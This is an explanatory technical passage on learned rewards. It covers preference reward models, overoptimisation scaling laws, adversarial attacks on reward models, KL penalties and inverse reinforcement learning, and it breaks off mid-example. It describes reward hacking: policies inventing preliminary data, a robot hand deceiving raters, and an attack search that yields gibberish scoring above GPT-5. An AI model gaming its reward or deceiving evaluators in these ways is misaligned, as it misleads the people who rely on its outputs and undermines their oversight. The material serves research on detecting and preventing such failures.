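The reward encourages a policy to make up data. Real grant abstracts often cite preliminary results, so an abstract without any looks less like the reference. A policy that admitted having no data would probably score worse than one that invented some.

The discriminator sees only a title and an abstract, and neither shows whether anyone ran the experiment. If one laboratory did the work and another invented it, but both wrote the same words, the two abstracts would get the same score. The discriminator can learn at most how plausible the claim sounds, and a larger discriminator or a longer run can't fix this. Bou and colleagues propose giving real research results to both the policy and the discriminator as a next step. The discriminator could then check the abstract against those results, provided the reference abstracts came with their results too.

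## Reward models trained on human preferences

A reviewer who knew that nobody had run the mouse experiment would reject the invented grant abstract, even if it closely resembled a real one. A preference reward model can learn from such judgments, so its score approximates human judgment better than a density ratio does, but policies still exploit it.

### What the Bradley-Terry loss fits

Each training example consists of a prompt x, the response y₁ that a rater preferred and the response y₂ that the rater rejected. The loss is

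L(r) = −E[ log σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ) ]

The sigmoid function σ turns the gap between the two rewards into a predicted probability that the rater prefers y₁. If 80% of raters prefer response A to response B, the loss is lowest when the model predicts 80%, which takes a gap of log(0.8/0.2), or 1.39. In general, the best possible rewards satisfy

r(x, A) − r(x, B) = log( share of raters who prefer A / share who prefer B )

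The reward gap between two responses reflects how many raters agree, not how much the difference matters to them. If nine raters in ten prefer A to B, the gap is 2.20, whether they prefer A because B has a misplaced comma or because B recommends a dangerous dose of a drug. A policy trained on both prompts gains as much reward from fixing the comma as from fixing the dose.

The formula also assumes that one number per response can explain every choice. If 60% of raters prefer A to B, 60% prefer B to C and 60% prefer C to A, no three numbers reproduce those shares, and the best fit gives all three responses the same reward.

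When raters never disagree about a pair, widening the gap between its two rewards always lowers the loss, so the size of the gap depends on when training stops. Christiano and colleagues limited this by assuming that a rater answers at random 10% of the time. With a gap of 10, a contrary label then adds about 3 to the loss instead of 10, so one careless answer has less influence on the reward.

Adding a constant to the reward of every response to a prompt leaves the loss unchanged. In the robot and Atari experiments of Christiano and colleagues, raters compared clips of equal length, so a constant added to every time step also cancelled. Such a constant can create survival or termination bias in a policy that controls how long its episodes last. The comparisons don't determine this constant, so Christiano and colleagues normalised the rewards to average zero. They removed variable-length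 episodes for a separate reason: the rules for ending an episode reveal information about the task. For example, instead of ending a robot's episode when it fell, they used a penalty that the policy had to learn.

The loss also does not constrain the scores of responses that no rater has compared. As with a discriminator, those scores depend on how the network extrapolates.

### Preference scores and density ratios

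The discriminator that Ma and colleagues used to imitate GPT-5 Chat has the same loss as a reward model trained on human preferences, but its labels are different. The score converges to a log density ratio when the teacher's response is always labeled as preferred, and to the log-odds of the raters' choices when they choose without regard to the source.

Suppose again that an expert makes a certain mistake in 1% of attempts and that 95% of raters prefer the correct act to the mistake. The table shows the mistake's score minus the correct act's score.

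| Policy's error rate | Discriminator's logit | Preference reward |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | −4.60 | −2.94 |
| 1% | 0 | −2.94 |
| 0.1% | +2.31 | −2.94 |

The preference reward keeps penalising the mistake even when the policy matches or surpasses the expert. But how well the reward model learns this penalty still depends on how often the policy errs. At an error rate of 0.1%, a thousand comparisons between the policy's outputs contain about two mistakes.

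Some preference models mix the two kinds of label. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, trained policies on nine games using human demonstrations and comparisons of 1.7-second clips. In one version, they automatically added comparisons that labelled a demonstration clip as better than a clip from the early policy. These labels helped in *Hero*, *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Private Eye*, where a policy rarely scores by exploring randomly. They hurt in *Breakout*, because the human player never used the strong strategy of tunnelling behind the wall.

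### Fooling the raters

A reward model that predicts its raters perfectly will also reproduce their mistakes. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a post about experiments by Christiano and colleagues, describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object. It learned to hold its empty hand between the camera and the object, so that it appeared to be grasping it.

If the raters preferred those clips, the reward model's high scores accurately reflected their preferences, and more comparisons from the same camera would have reinforced the trick. OpenAI instead drew thick white lines in the scene to help raters judge depth.

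Raters can also give a policy misleading feedback without being fooled. When Ibarz and colleagues replaced their simulated rater with contractors, results were similar in most games but clearly worse in *Breakout*, *Pong* and *Montezuma's Revenge*. The contractors favoured clips in which the policy seemed to be exploring in a promising direction. They meant this as encouragement, but the policy learned to repeat those movements without making progress. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the contractors also penalised dying, which doesn't lower the game's score.

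Hints in human preferences can also help a policy learn. Christiano and colleagues asked contractors to prefer clips in which a four-legged robot stood upright. The robot learned to walk better from their labels than from labels that a program generated using the true objective.

### Fooling the reward model

A policy can also find outputs that the reward model scores highly but raters would not. Ibarz and colleagues isolated this problem by using a program as the rater. It preferred whichever clip earned more points in the game, so a misleading camera angle couldn't affect its choice.

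In one experiment, researchers first trained a policy and a reward model together on 6,800 comparisons collected throughout training. They then froze the reward model from the best run and trained a new policy on it from scratch. The new policy did not do significantly better than the first in any game. It did much worse in *Hero*, *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Private Eye*, where the predicted reward rose dramatically while the true score collapsed.

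Christiano and colleagues found a similar failure when they collected comparisons only at the start of training. The reward model learned only part of the objective from these early comparisons. In *Pong*, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, so it kept the same volley going indefinitely.

Ibarz and colleagues saw no persistent reward hacking when comparisons arrived throughout training, but the true score did fall temporarily while the predicted reward rose, especially when some labels were wrong. The exploit disappears once it is common enough for raters to see it and mark it down. Continued comparisons therefore give a reward model the same advantage that a co-trained discriminator has over a frozen one, except that people have to supply the labels.

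New labels don't solve the robot hand problem, because the raters would approve the trick again. To find out whether a policy is exploiting the reward model's mistakes or the raters' own, researchers can show the raters its highest-scoring outputs. If the raters dislike them, the reward model is at fault, and those comparisons are useful training data. If the raters like them, someone with better information, such as a second camera or the correct answer, has to check whether the raters are right.

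### The overoptimisation experiment of 2022

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how the true reward changes as a policy optimises a learned one. Human labels would have cost too much for the number of measurements they needed, so a large reward model played the part of the humans:

1. A language model wrote pairs of responses, and a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters marked the one it scored higher as preferred.
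2. Smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, trained on up to 90,000 of these comparisons.
3. A policy optimised a proxy's score, and the gold model scored the result.

They optimised the proxy with reinforcement learning, mostly without a KL penalty, and with best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses from the starting policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The KL divergence of best-of-n from the starting policy is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 for n = 1,000.

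One prompt asked what is full of holes but still holds water. Among 10 responses, a small proxy gave its highest score, 0.23, to "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. Among 100 responses, it gave its highest score, 0.90, to a description of a tornado, which had a gold score of −0.34.

Single prompts are noisy, but the average over many prompts followed a smooth curve. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The gain in gold score was

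best-of-n: R(d) = d · (a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d · (a − b · log d)

The coefficient a describes the early gains, and b describes how quickly further optimisation erodes them. Both differ between the two methods and between reward models. Gao and colleagues plot the coefficients but don't list their values, so the following examples use invented ones.

For best-of-n, the slope of the curve is a − 2bd, which is zero at d = a/(2b). The peak gain is a²/(4b). With a = 1 and b = 0.2, the peak comes at d = 2.5, a KL divergence of 6.25, which takes about 1,400 responses. The gold score has then risen by 1.25. It would return to its starting level at d = 5, but reaching that point would take about 200 billion responses. (A caption in the paper gives a/(2b) as the maximum gold score, but this is the distance at which the maximum occurs.)

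For reinforcement learning, the slope of the gain is a − b · log d − b, which is zero at d = exp(a/b − 1). The peak gain is b times that distance. With a = 0.6 and b = 0.2, the gain peaks at 1.48 when d = e², or 7.39, where the KL divergence is 55. It falls back to zero at d = e³, or 20.1.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. Larger proxy reward models had smaller values of b, so they withstood more optimisation. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance, and training on the same comparisons repeatedly didn't help. A policy with 6 billion parameters reached its peak at almost the same KL divergence as one with 1.2 billion.

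Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to achieve the same improvement, so KL divergence is a poor way to compare how hard different methods have optimised a reward. Adding a KL penalty during reinforcement learning had little benefit beyond stopping the policy earlier. The gold score at a given KL divergence was about the same with or without the penalty, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

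Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the gold score mainly to outputs unlike the proxy's training data, where a rule such as "longer answers are better" no longer holds. Random error in the proxy can't explain the fall. Suppose the proxy score equals the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and the noise follow bell curves of equal width. Selecting for a high proxy score then selects equally for quality and for noise, so the gold score rises half as fast as the proxy score and never declines.

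They also used their formula to estimate the benefit of collecting new comparisons and retraining the proxy k times. If a and b stay the same and the distances from each round add up to d, the gain rises by b · d · log k. In the example above, four rounds would add 2.05 at d = 7.39, more than doubling the gain. This estimate is calculated, not measured in an experiment, and it can't hold for large k because the predicted gain grows without limit.

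The experiment does not test whether a policy can fool raters, because the gold model's score is correct by definition. A policy trained on real human comparisons can exploit both raters' errors and the reward model's, so its true quality may peak earlier than such a curve suggests.

### What later work confirms and revises

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for how their coefficients depend on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

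√( min( log M, K ) )

They derive this from a simplified model in which the gold rewards of responses are normally distributed with standard deviation s. If a policy starts out making choices that don't depend on the rewards, then moving it a KL divergence of K from that starting point can gain at most s · √(2K). This matches the early part of Gao and colleagues' curves, where the gain is roughly proportional to d.

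The amount of data sets a second limit. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, and the policy has no information about the rest. The best of 2M draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation s lies about s · √(2 log 2M) above the average. Increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises this limit only from about 3.8 to 5.2 standard deviations, even if every comparison is relevant to every prompt.

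To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on labels from a 70-billion-parameter gold model. They varied M over the same range, from 600 to 300,000, and found the highest gold score reachable with each proxy. With noiseless labels, the formula explained 97–99% of the variation in these peaks. When they added enough noise to flip a third of the labels, it explained about 95–96%.

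There is strong evidence that growth is slow, but weaker evidence for this exact formula. For the smallest proxy, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation and log M explained 99.0%, while M explained only 57.1%. With noisy labels, log M fitted the smallest proxy slightly better, but the square root had a clearer advantage with larger proxies.

The formula suggests a KL budget of about log M, or 12.6 for M = 300,000 comparisons. That figure doesn't apply directly to reinforcement learning, which uses much more KL for the same gain. Aouad and colleagues tested only best-of-n and an idealised calculation of the best KL-penalised policy, and used no human labels.

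Their mathematical model also differs from the older experiment in its proxy, which gives each response its expected gold reward given the available comparisons. Optimising this proxy further can stop raising the expected gold reward, but it can't lower it. The decline in Gao and colleagues' curves therefore comes from reward models that generalise incorrectly from limited data, not from the lack of data alone.

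Overoptimization also occurs in direct alignment methods, such as DPO, which train a policy on the comparisons themselves, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits these methods, with GPT-4's preferences in place of the gold score. Its typical error was half that of a quadratic curve. Correcting for answer length didn't prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

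The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) still uses these curves as the standard description of overoptimisation, but it goes too far in calling them proof of Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being good once it becomes a target. The size of the decline varies between set-ups. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025), Bukharin, Qian and colleagues trained a policy for three times as long as was best for its gold score. Many of its answers were still good, with minor quirks such as too much formatting. They found an answer with an above-average proxy score and an extremely low gold score on only 1.3% of test prompts.

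### Gibberish that outscores GPT-5

Ordinary training may reveal few serious errors in the reward model because the policy starts from fluent text and stays near it. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) removes this restriction. An attacking language model writes a response, and a fixed table replaces each token with another, which turns the text into nonsense. The reward model scores the nonsense, and reinforcement learning trains the attacker to raise that score, with no KL penalty. The attacker needs no access to the reward model's weights.

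The main target was Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which ranked first on RewardBench 2, a test of how well reward models pick the better response. The table shows its average scores on 100 prompts.

| Response | Average reward | Share that beat GPT-5's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Random tokens | −3.42 | 0% |
| GPT-5's answer | 17.48 | |
| Gibberish, token numbers read with another model's vocabulary | 33.64 | 97.6% |
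| Gibberish, tokens shuffled at random | 43.78 | 100% |

Random tokens scored low, so this reward model doesn't simply overrate anything unfamiliar. Someone who tested it on random nonsense would have concluded that it was safe, because finding the errors took a search.

The result shows that a reward model can rank high on a benchmark and still make enormous errors elsewhere. It doesn't mean that normal training will end in gibberish, because the replacement table is meant to lead the attacker to text that a normal policy would rarely produce.

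### Training on adversarial examples

People can use high-scoring bad responses as training data. Bukharin and colleagues automated this with Adv-RM, which needs two reward models. An attacking policy searches for responses that the target model scores above average and the second model scores very low. The large disagreement suggests that the response is both unusual and bad.

The method pairs about 1,000 of these responses with ordinary ones and, without human labeling, marks the ordinary response in each pair as preferred. It adds these pairs to the original comparisons and trains a new reward model from scratch. After two rounds, the same attack no longer succeeded.

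Policies trained on the resulting reward models kept improving on their starting point for two to three times as many steps as those trained on ordinary ones. In the version with a gold model, the best score rose only slightly, so the main benefit was that performance didn't fall afterwards. The whole process took 672 GPU hours, compared with 224 for standard training. Adding many more than 1,000 adversarial examples made the results worse, probably because the examples were too similar.

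Accuracy on the original RewardBench rose only from 83.3% to 84.0%, which doesn't reflect most of the difference between the two reward models. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, likewise conclude from a survey of reasoning tasks that accuracy in choosing the better response may not predict how useful a reward model is in training.

The main weakness of adversarial training is that it covers only the kinds of error the attacker finds. Adv-RM's attacker generates ordinary text, so it would probably miss the gibberish Zhang and colleagues found. It also misses any bad response that both reward models score highly.

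Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) studied this limitation in reward models and search engines in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*. They altered texts with typing errors, deliberately chosen word swaps and irrelevant sentences, and penalised a model whenever an altered text scored higher than the original. Training against one kind of attack often failed to protect against others. Training against several kinds together protected better, and policies trained on the resulting reward models showed less reward hacking.

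They also found that testing with a small search makes models look more robust than they are. Models that seemed secure against a weaker search could fail against one that tried 256 changes at each of up to 512 steps. A claim that a reward model resists attack therefore means little unless it states the size of the search.

### Ensembles of reward models

An ensemble consists of several reward models trained with different random seeds or on different samples of the data. The policy is trained to maximise their average score, sometimes minus a penalty for disagreement. A response that exploits a quirk of one model should receive less reward from the others.

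How well this works depends on whether the models make the same errors. If each model's error has variance v and the correlation between any two errors is ρ, the variance of the error in the average of k models is

v · ( ρ + (1 − ρ)/k )

If the models' errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging five models reduces the error variance by 40%, and adding more can never reduce it by more than 50%. Models trained on the same comparisons tend to share errors because they all learn the raters' biases, so an ensemble would also have given the robot hand's trick a high score.

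According to Bukharin and colleagues, earlier experiments showed that ensembles of reward models slow reward hacking but don't prevent it. In their own tests, disagreement between two reward models was almost unrelated to the quality of ordinary responses (a correlation of −0.05), but the correlation was −0.70 among responses written to provoke disagreement. Disagreement is therefore useful for detecting extreme cases, but penalising it throughout training mostly adds noise.

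Ensembles have also had mixed results in choosing which outputs to show raters. Christiano and colleagues selected the clips on which three reward models disagreed most, which worsened performance on some tasks. Ibarz and colleagues got no improvement from the same idea and chose clips at random.

### Why a small average error can cause a large loss

Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that reward models with the same validation loss withstand optimisation equally well, regardless of their size or how much data they were trained on. A lower loss may therefore be a good sign when comparing similar models, but it doesn't guarantee how a policy will behave.

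Suppose a starting policy gives a bad answer worth 0 once in 10,000 attempts and otherwise gives ordinary answers worth 0.5. A reward model scores the ordinary answers correctly but scores the bad one as 1. Its average error on the starting policy's output is only 0.0001. A policy that maximises this reward gives the bad answer every time, so the average value of its answers falls from about 0.5 to 0.

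In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) prove that a sufficiently small average error in the reward model guarantees low regret, which is how much true reward the trained policy loses compared with the best possible one. But for any fixed error above zero, some realistic data distributions allow a reward model with that error to produce a policy with high regret.

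The rarer the bad outputs are, the more accurate the reward model must be. In the example, the average error would have to fall below 0.00005 to ensure that the bad answer scored less than an ordinary one. Language models give many bad responses a probability far below one in 10,000, so no test set of realistic size could show that a reward model was accurate enough.

Training a reward model minimises its average error over the data, while optimising a policy against it searches for the highest reward. A single overrated response can therefore determine what the policy does, even though it has almost no effect on the average error. Collecting comparisons during policy training helps because the overrated response becomes common in the data as soon as the policy starts to favour it.

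### When a KL penalty fails

A KL penalty can prevent the failure in this example if it is strong enough. Under the best KL-penalised policy, the odds of the bad answer are its original odds times exp(0.5/β), where 0.5 is its advantage in predicted reward. At β = 0.1, the policy gives the bad answer 1.5% of the time. At β = 0.05 it does so 69% of the time, and at β = 0.02 almost always. The safe value of β depends on the size of the reward model's worst errors, which the designer doesn't know. Fluri and colleagues prove that high regret can remain possible under this kind of regularisation too.

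For some reward models, no value of β is safe. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the learned reward as the true value of a response plus an error. The outcome depends on how quickly the probability of an error falls as its size grows. The error is light-tailed if this probability falls at least exponentially, and heavy-tailed if it falls more slowly, for example as a power of the error's size.

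Suppose a policy moves 1% of its probability to responses whose error exceeds 10,000, which raises its average reward by at least 100. If the chance of an error above t is 1/t² under the starting policy, that policy produces such responses once in 100 million attempts, and the new policy's KL divergence from it is only 0.13. If the chance is e^(−t), the KL divergence is about 100.

When a reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, a policy can raise its reward without limit by shifting ever smaller amounts of probability onto ever rarer responses that the model overrates, while its KL divergence from the starting policy shrinks towards zero. If the errors are unrelated to quality, the policy's responses are on average no better than the starting policy's. A penalty proportional to the divergence can't prevent this, however large its coefficient β is.

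Kwa and colleagues prove that relaxing the penalty improves the true value when errors are light-tailed and independent of quality. They measured existing reward models and found their scores consistent with light tails. But the proof also requires independence. In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, the gold score eventually fell, which suggests that the proxies' errors were largest on responses that were actually bad.

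Zhang and colleagues' gibberish illustrates how much the KL penalty's protection depends on its weight, β. If each of 2,048 tokens had a one-in-a-million chance under the starting model, a policy that always wrote the same gibberish would have a KL divergence of about 28,000. At β = 0.001, the weight used in Generative Adversarial Distillation, the penalty would be about 28 points. The better of the two attacks scored 26 points above GPT-5's answers, so the penalty would barely cancel the gain, and shorter or more probable gibberish could still produce a net gain.

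The KL penalty protects least against bad behaviour that the starting model already shows often. Suppose a model answers with confident but invented facts 20% of the time, and raters who don't check them prefer those answers. A policy that does this every time has a KL divergence of log 5, or 1.6, from the starting model. At β = 0.1, the penalty is only 0.16 points, so even a slight preference among the raters would outweigh it.

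## Reusing a learned reward in a new environment

Fresh comparisons, ensembles and KL penalties can keep a policy from exploiting a learned reward in the environment the reward came from. They don't help much when someone keeps the reward but changes the environment, for example by moving a wall or giving a robot different legs. A reward that trains a policy to match an expert perfectly in one environment can still train a bad policy in another.

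Economists have the same problem when they predict the effects of a new law. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) gives the example of Denmark, which has taxed new cars heavily for so long that past purchases can't show what a lower tax would do. Researchers instead estimated what car owners value, then calculated what those owners would buy under other taxes. In machine learning, inferring an expert's reward from its behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning.

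### One behaviour, many rewards

A reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, including the expert's, so behaviour alone can never single out one reward. A discriminator's score also depends on the environment, because the environment affects the density ratio through how often the expert visits each state and what it does there. If a wall forces the expert to walk around its left end, the squares on the left score highly. After someone moves the wall so that only the right end is open, the same scores still reward a policy for going left.

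Reward shaping is another source of ambiguity. Give every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and replace the reward r with

r + γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

where s' is the next state. The γΦ(s') added at one step cancels against the −Φ(s') at the next step, once discounting is included. In an episode that never ends, only −Φ of the starting state remains. Every policy's total changes by that same amount, so the best policy stays the best.

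Suppose a robot stands at a junction. Turning left takes it to a dock, where it earns 1, and turning right takes it to a puddle, where it loses 1. From either place it returns to the junction. This example, adapted from Fu and colleagues, uses a discount of 0.9 and potentials of 0 for the junction, 1 for the dock and −1 for the puddle.

| Move | True reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Turn left at the junction | 0 | 0.9 |
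| Turn right at the junction | 0 | −0.9 |
| Return from the dock | 1 | 0 |
| Return from the puddle | −1 | 0 |

A robot that always turns left earns 4.74 in total under either reward. If the dock and the puddle swap places, the shaped reward for turning left is still 0.9, so a policy trained on it goes to the puddle every time and earns −4.74 under the true reward, while turning right would have earned 4.74.

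The failure comes from storing the shaping formula's result as a fixed reward for an action, because that reward depends on the old layout. The formula itself still works. If the program recalculated it using the place the robot actually reached, turning left would now score −0.9 and the best policy would be correct again.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out every reward that fits a given behaviour. They assume an expert that chooses slightly at random, with π(a | s) proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/λ). Q(s, a) is the total reward the expert can expect after taking action a, and λ sets how random its choices are. (Such an expert is optimal if it also earns a bonus for the randomness, or entropy, of its choices.) For any function v of the state, the reward

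r(s, a) = λ · log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ · E[v(s')]

produces exactly the observed policy, and no other reward does.

The function v is the value of each state, meaning the total reward the expert expects from there. The policy provides no information about v, because it shows how strongly the expert prefers one action to another but not whether that preference comes from immediate or later reward. With 20 states and 5 actions, a reward consists of 100 numbers. The expert's action probabilities give 80 independent constraints on them, so 20 remain undetermined however many demonstrations there are.

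### AIRL's structured discriminator

AIRL, the method of Fu and colleagues, tries to separate the immediate reward from the value of later states. It starts by restricting the form of the discriminator:

D(s, a) = exp f(s, a) / ( exp f(s, a) + π(a | s) )

Here π(a | s) is the current policy's probability of taking action a in state s. The program computes that probability and inserts it, so training the discriminator adjusts only f. The discriminator's logit is f(s, a) − log π(a | s).

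When the policy matches the expert, D is ½ everywhere, as in GAIL, but f still varies because it must equal the logarithm of the expert's probability of taking each action. This corrects one fault of the density ratio, which rewards an expert's mistake if the policy makes it less often than the expert does. If the expert errs in 1% of attempts and the policy reaches the state as often as the expert, f is log 0.01, or −4.61, for the mistake and log 0.99, or −0.01, for the correct act, so the correct act scores higher, as it should.

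This unrestricted f still doesn't transfer. For a slightly random expert with λ = 1, log π(a | s) equals Q(s, a) − V(s), where V(s) is the value of the state. This difference, called the advantage, measures how good an action is in the training environment. In the robot example, such an expert would turn left 86% of the time, so f would be −0.15 for left and −1.95 for right. The gap of 1.8 is the same as in the shaped column of the table, so f also favours the puddle after the swap.

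Fu and colleagues therefore split f into a reward term g and a shaping term h:

f(s, a, s') = g(s) + γh(s') − h(s)

In an environment without chance, the expert's advantage has the same form:

advantage = r(s) + γV(s') − V(s)

If the two expressions agree for every possible move, h can match V and g can match r. Under the right conditions, this is the only solution, apart from a constant added to each. The designer then discards h, which depends on the old environment, and trains a new policy on g alone.

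As with other learned rewards, the unknown constant is harmless only if the policy can't change the length of its episodes.

### What the proof assumes

The proof that g recovers the true reward rests on four assumptions, and on training that actually reaches the optimum.

- **Deterministic dynamics.** The same action in the same state always has the same result. With random transitions, f is only a noisy estimate of the advantage, based on one sampled next state.
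- **A true reward that depends only on the state.** The term g(s) can't represent the energy cost of a movement or a preference for gentle braking, unless the state records them.
- **Decomposability.** Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step. Links also chain, so if A is linked to B and B to C, then A is linked to C. The condition requires all states to be linked.
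- **An optimal expert.** The expert must choose in the slightly random way described above, with the true reward as its goal. The method interprets a systematic mistake as a preference.

The robot's environment fails the third condition. The junction leads only to the dock or the puddle, and both lead only to the junction, so no state leads to both the junction and the dock. Adding 1.8 to the junction's reward and subtracting 2 from the other two gives rewards of 1.8 for the junction, −1 for the dock and −3 for the puddle. Each gain of 1.8 is followed one step later by a loss of 2, which the discount factor of 0.9 reduces to 1.8, so the robot behaves as before.

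Suppose a new environment lets the robot park anywhere. Under the true reward, it should drive to the dock and stay, for a total of 9. Under the altered reward, it should stay at the junction, where its true reward is zero. If the robot had been able to park during training, the junction would have been linked to both other places, and the demonstrations would have ruled out the altered reward.

Cao and colleagues found that the original condition is unclear about what the expert's actions must do. If every state can lead to every other, but only by chance, and the expert has just one action, then all the states are linked but watching the expert reveals nothing about its reward. They proved a corrected version, in which decomposability is necessary and sufficient if transitions are deterministic, or if each state offers at least as many truly different actions as it has possible next states.

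### The 16-state test, the maze and the ant

Fu and colleagues first tested AIRL on small environments with 16 states, 4 actions and randomly drawn transitions. The true reward was 1 for any action in one particular state and 0 elsewhere. AIRL recovered this reward up to a constant when its reward term depended only on the state, but recovered a shaped advantage when the term also depended on the action. They then drew new transitions and trained new policies on each learned reward. Policies trained on the state-only reward behaved optimally, while those trained on the other reward did only slightly better than acting at random.

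In the second test, a point had to reach a goal in a small maze. During training it had to go around the left side of a wall, but in the new maze only the right side was open. No method except state-only AIRL consistently reached the goal. GAIL's policy, which scored −29.9, still headed for the left side, as did policies trained on the action-dependent rewards.

The third test used the ant, a simulated four-legged robot that learned to run forwards. The researchers then shrank and disabled its two front legs and trained a new policy on the learned reward.

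| Method | Score with two legs disabled |
|---|---|
| Policy trained on the true reward | 315.5 |
| State-only AIRL | 130.3 |
| GAN-GCL, an earlier method that scores whole trajectories | about −44 |
| GAIL's original policy | −58.8 |

With AIRL's reward, the ant turned to face forwards and crawled on its two back legs, a gait absent from the demonstrations. However, it reached only 41% of the score achieved with the true reward.

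In the comparison with GAIL, Fu and colleagues moved GAIL's finished policy to the damaged ant but did not train a new policy on GAIL's reward. The result shows that copied movements fail on a different body, as expected, but not how well GAIL's discriminator would have worked as a reward.

Two details of the training may also have helped AIRL. Its reward term g was a linear function in the robot tasks, so it had little capacity to encode the old gait. The researchers kept output from the previous 20 rounds among the discriminator's negatives, so that the final reward did not reflect only the latest policy.

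Restricting the reward to states can make imitation worse in the original environment. On the undamaged ant, state-only AIRL scored 1,089, compared with 1,239 for the unrestricted version and 1,359 for GAIL. On a two-legged runner called Half-Cheetah, the restriction cut AIRL's score from 1,840 to 892.

### Is the training algorithm to blame?

Several later studies found that AIRL's rewards transferred poorly. In *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) reply that those studies used an unsuitable training algorithm, soft actor-critic (SAC). This popular reinforcement learning method learns quickly by reusing past experience, and it adds a bonus for random behaviour. According to their analysis, the bonus leaves a trace of the expert's policy in the recovered reward, and that policy depends on the original environment.

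One recommendation is to learn the reward with PPO, which trains only on fresh experience, and to use SAC only in the new environment. Tests covered three changes of maze and two changes to the ant, with five runs each. In all five cases, this combination performed nearly as well as training on the true reward, while rewards learned with SAC transferred badly.

These results are good evidence that the algorithm matters, but the explanation is less convincing. The analysis assumes an expert that earns no bonus for randomness and a learner that does. Fu and colleagues assumed that the expert earns it too, in which case the extra term doesn't appear. The problem may therefore come from the mismatch between expert and learner rather than the bonus itself. A follow-up, *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zhou and Zhou, 2024), instead attributes the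 problem to the high variance of updates that reuse old experience. Its calculation relies on importance weights, which correct for the age of the data, but SAC doesn't normally use them.

Both papers also replace decomposability with a condition on a matrix P, which holds the probability of moving from each state to each other state under the expert's policy:

rank(P − I) = number of states − 1

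I is the identity matrix, and the rank is the number of linearly independent rows. The condition means that the expert must end up moving among the same set of states wherever it starts. The follow-up uses random matrix theory to show that large, randomly drawn environments almost always meet this condition. It concludes that poor transfer comes from the training algorithm, not from AIRL's design.

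The rank condition does not guarantee recovery, so that conclusion doesn't follow. The robot's environment satisfies the condition, since the expert always ends up moving between the junction and the dock, and the rank is 2 for three states. Yet the altered reward of 1.8, −1 and −3 explains the expert's behaviour just as well as the true one. The proof sets the right-hand side of an equation to zero, but that side is the unknown difference between two rewards.

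The condition isn't necessary either. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which a middle state leads to itself and two others with equal probability, and the expert can never leave either of those two. All the states are linked, but the rank is only 1, so they conclude that AIRL can't recover the reward. That is right if the moves happen by chance, but if the expert chooses its destination, the corrected condition of Cao and colleagues holds and the expert's choices identify the reward. Both cases can have the same matrix P, because P averages over the expert's actions.

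### Demonstrations from two environments

A designer who can't assume the reward depends only on the state can collect demonstrations in more than one environment. After the dock and the puddle swap places, an expert turns right. The shaped reward in the first table predicts a left turn, so demonstrations from the swapped environment rule it out.

Cao and colleagues proved that the behaviour of two experts with the same reward determines that reward up to a constant, if their environments or discount factors differ enough. Each expert's behaviour alone determines the reward except for one unknown value per state. Because the experts share a reward, every state-action pair gives an equation relating the two sets of unknown values.

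*Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes how this can fail. If two different shapings of the reward, one in each environment, produce the same new reward, that reward is consistent with both experts' behavior. Swapping the dock and the puddle rules out the fixed reward for turning left but still has this weakness. The robot alternates between the junction and somewhere else in both layouts, so the altered reward of 1.8, −1 and −3 still fits.

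*Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also studies two experts in different environments, and later work credits it with an exact test of whether two environments are different enough:

rank [ E − γP₀ , E − γP₁ ] = 2 × number of states − 1

P₀ and P₁ list the probability of each next state for every state and action, without averaging over the expert's choices. E marks which state each row belongs to. If the condition holds and the experts' policies are known exactly, the reward is determined up to a constant. This condition is unrelated to the one for a single expert.

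### A negated reward that nearly fits

In practice, nobody knows an expert's policy exactly. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) gives an example in which the rank test succeeds but a reward with the wrong sign explains both experts almost perfectly.

There are two states, 0 and 1, and two actions. The true reward is 1 in state 1 and 0 in state 0, and the discount is 0.9.

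1. In the first environment, the next state is 0 with probability 0.75, whatever the expert does. Its actions make no difference, so it chooses at random under the true reward and under its negative.
2. In the second environment, the next state is 0 with probability 0.25. The one exception is that action 0, taken in state 0, raises this probability by a small amount β.

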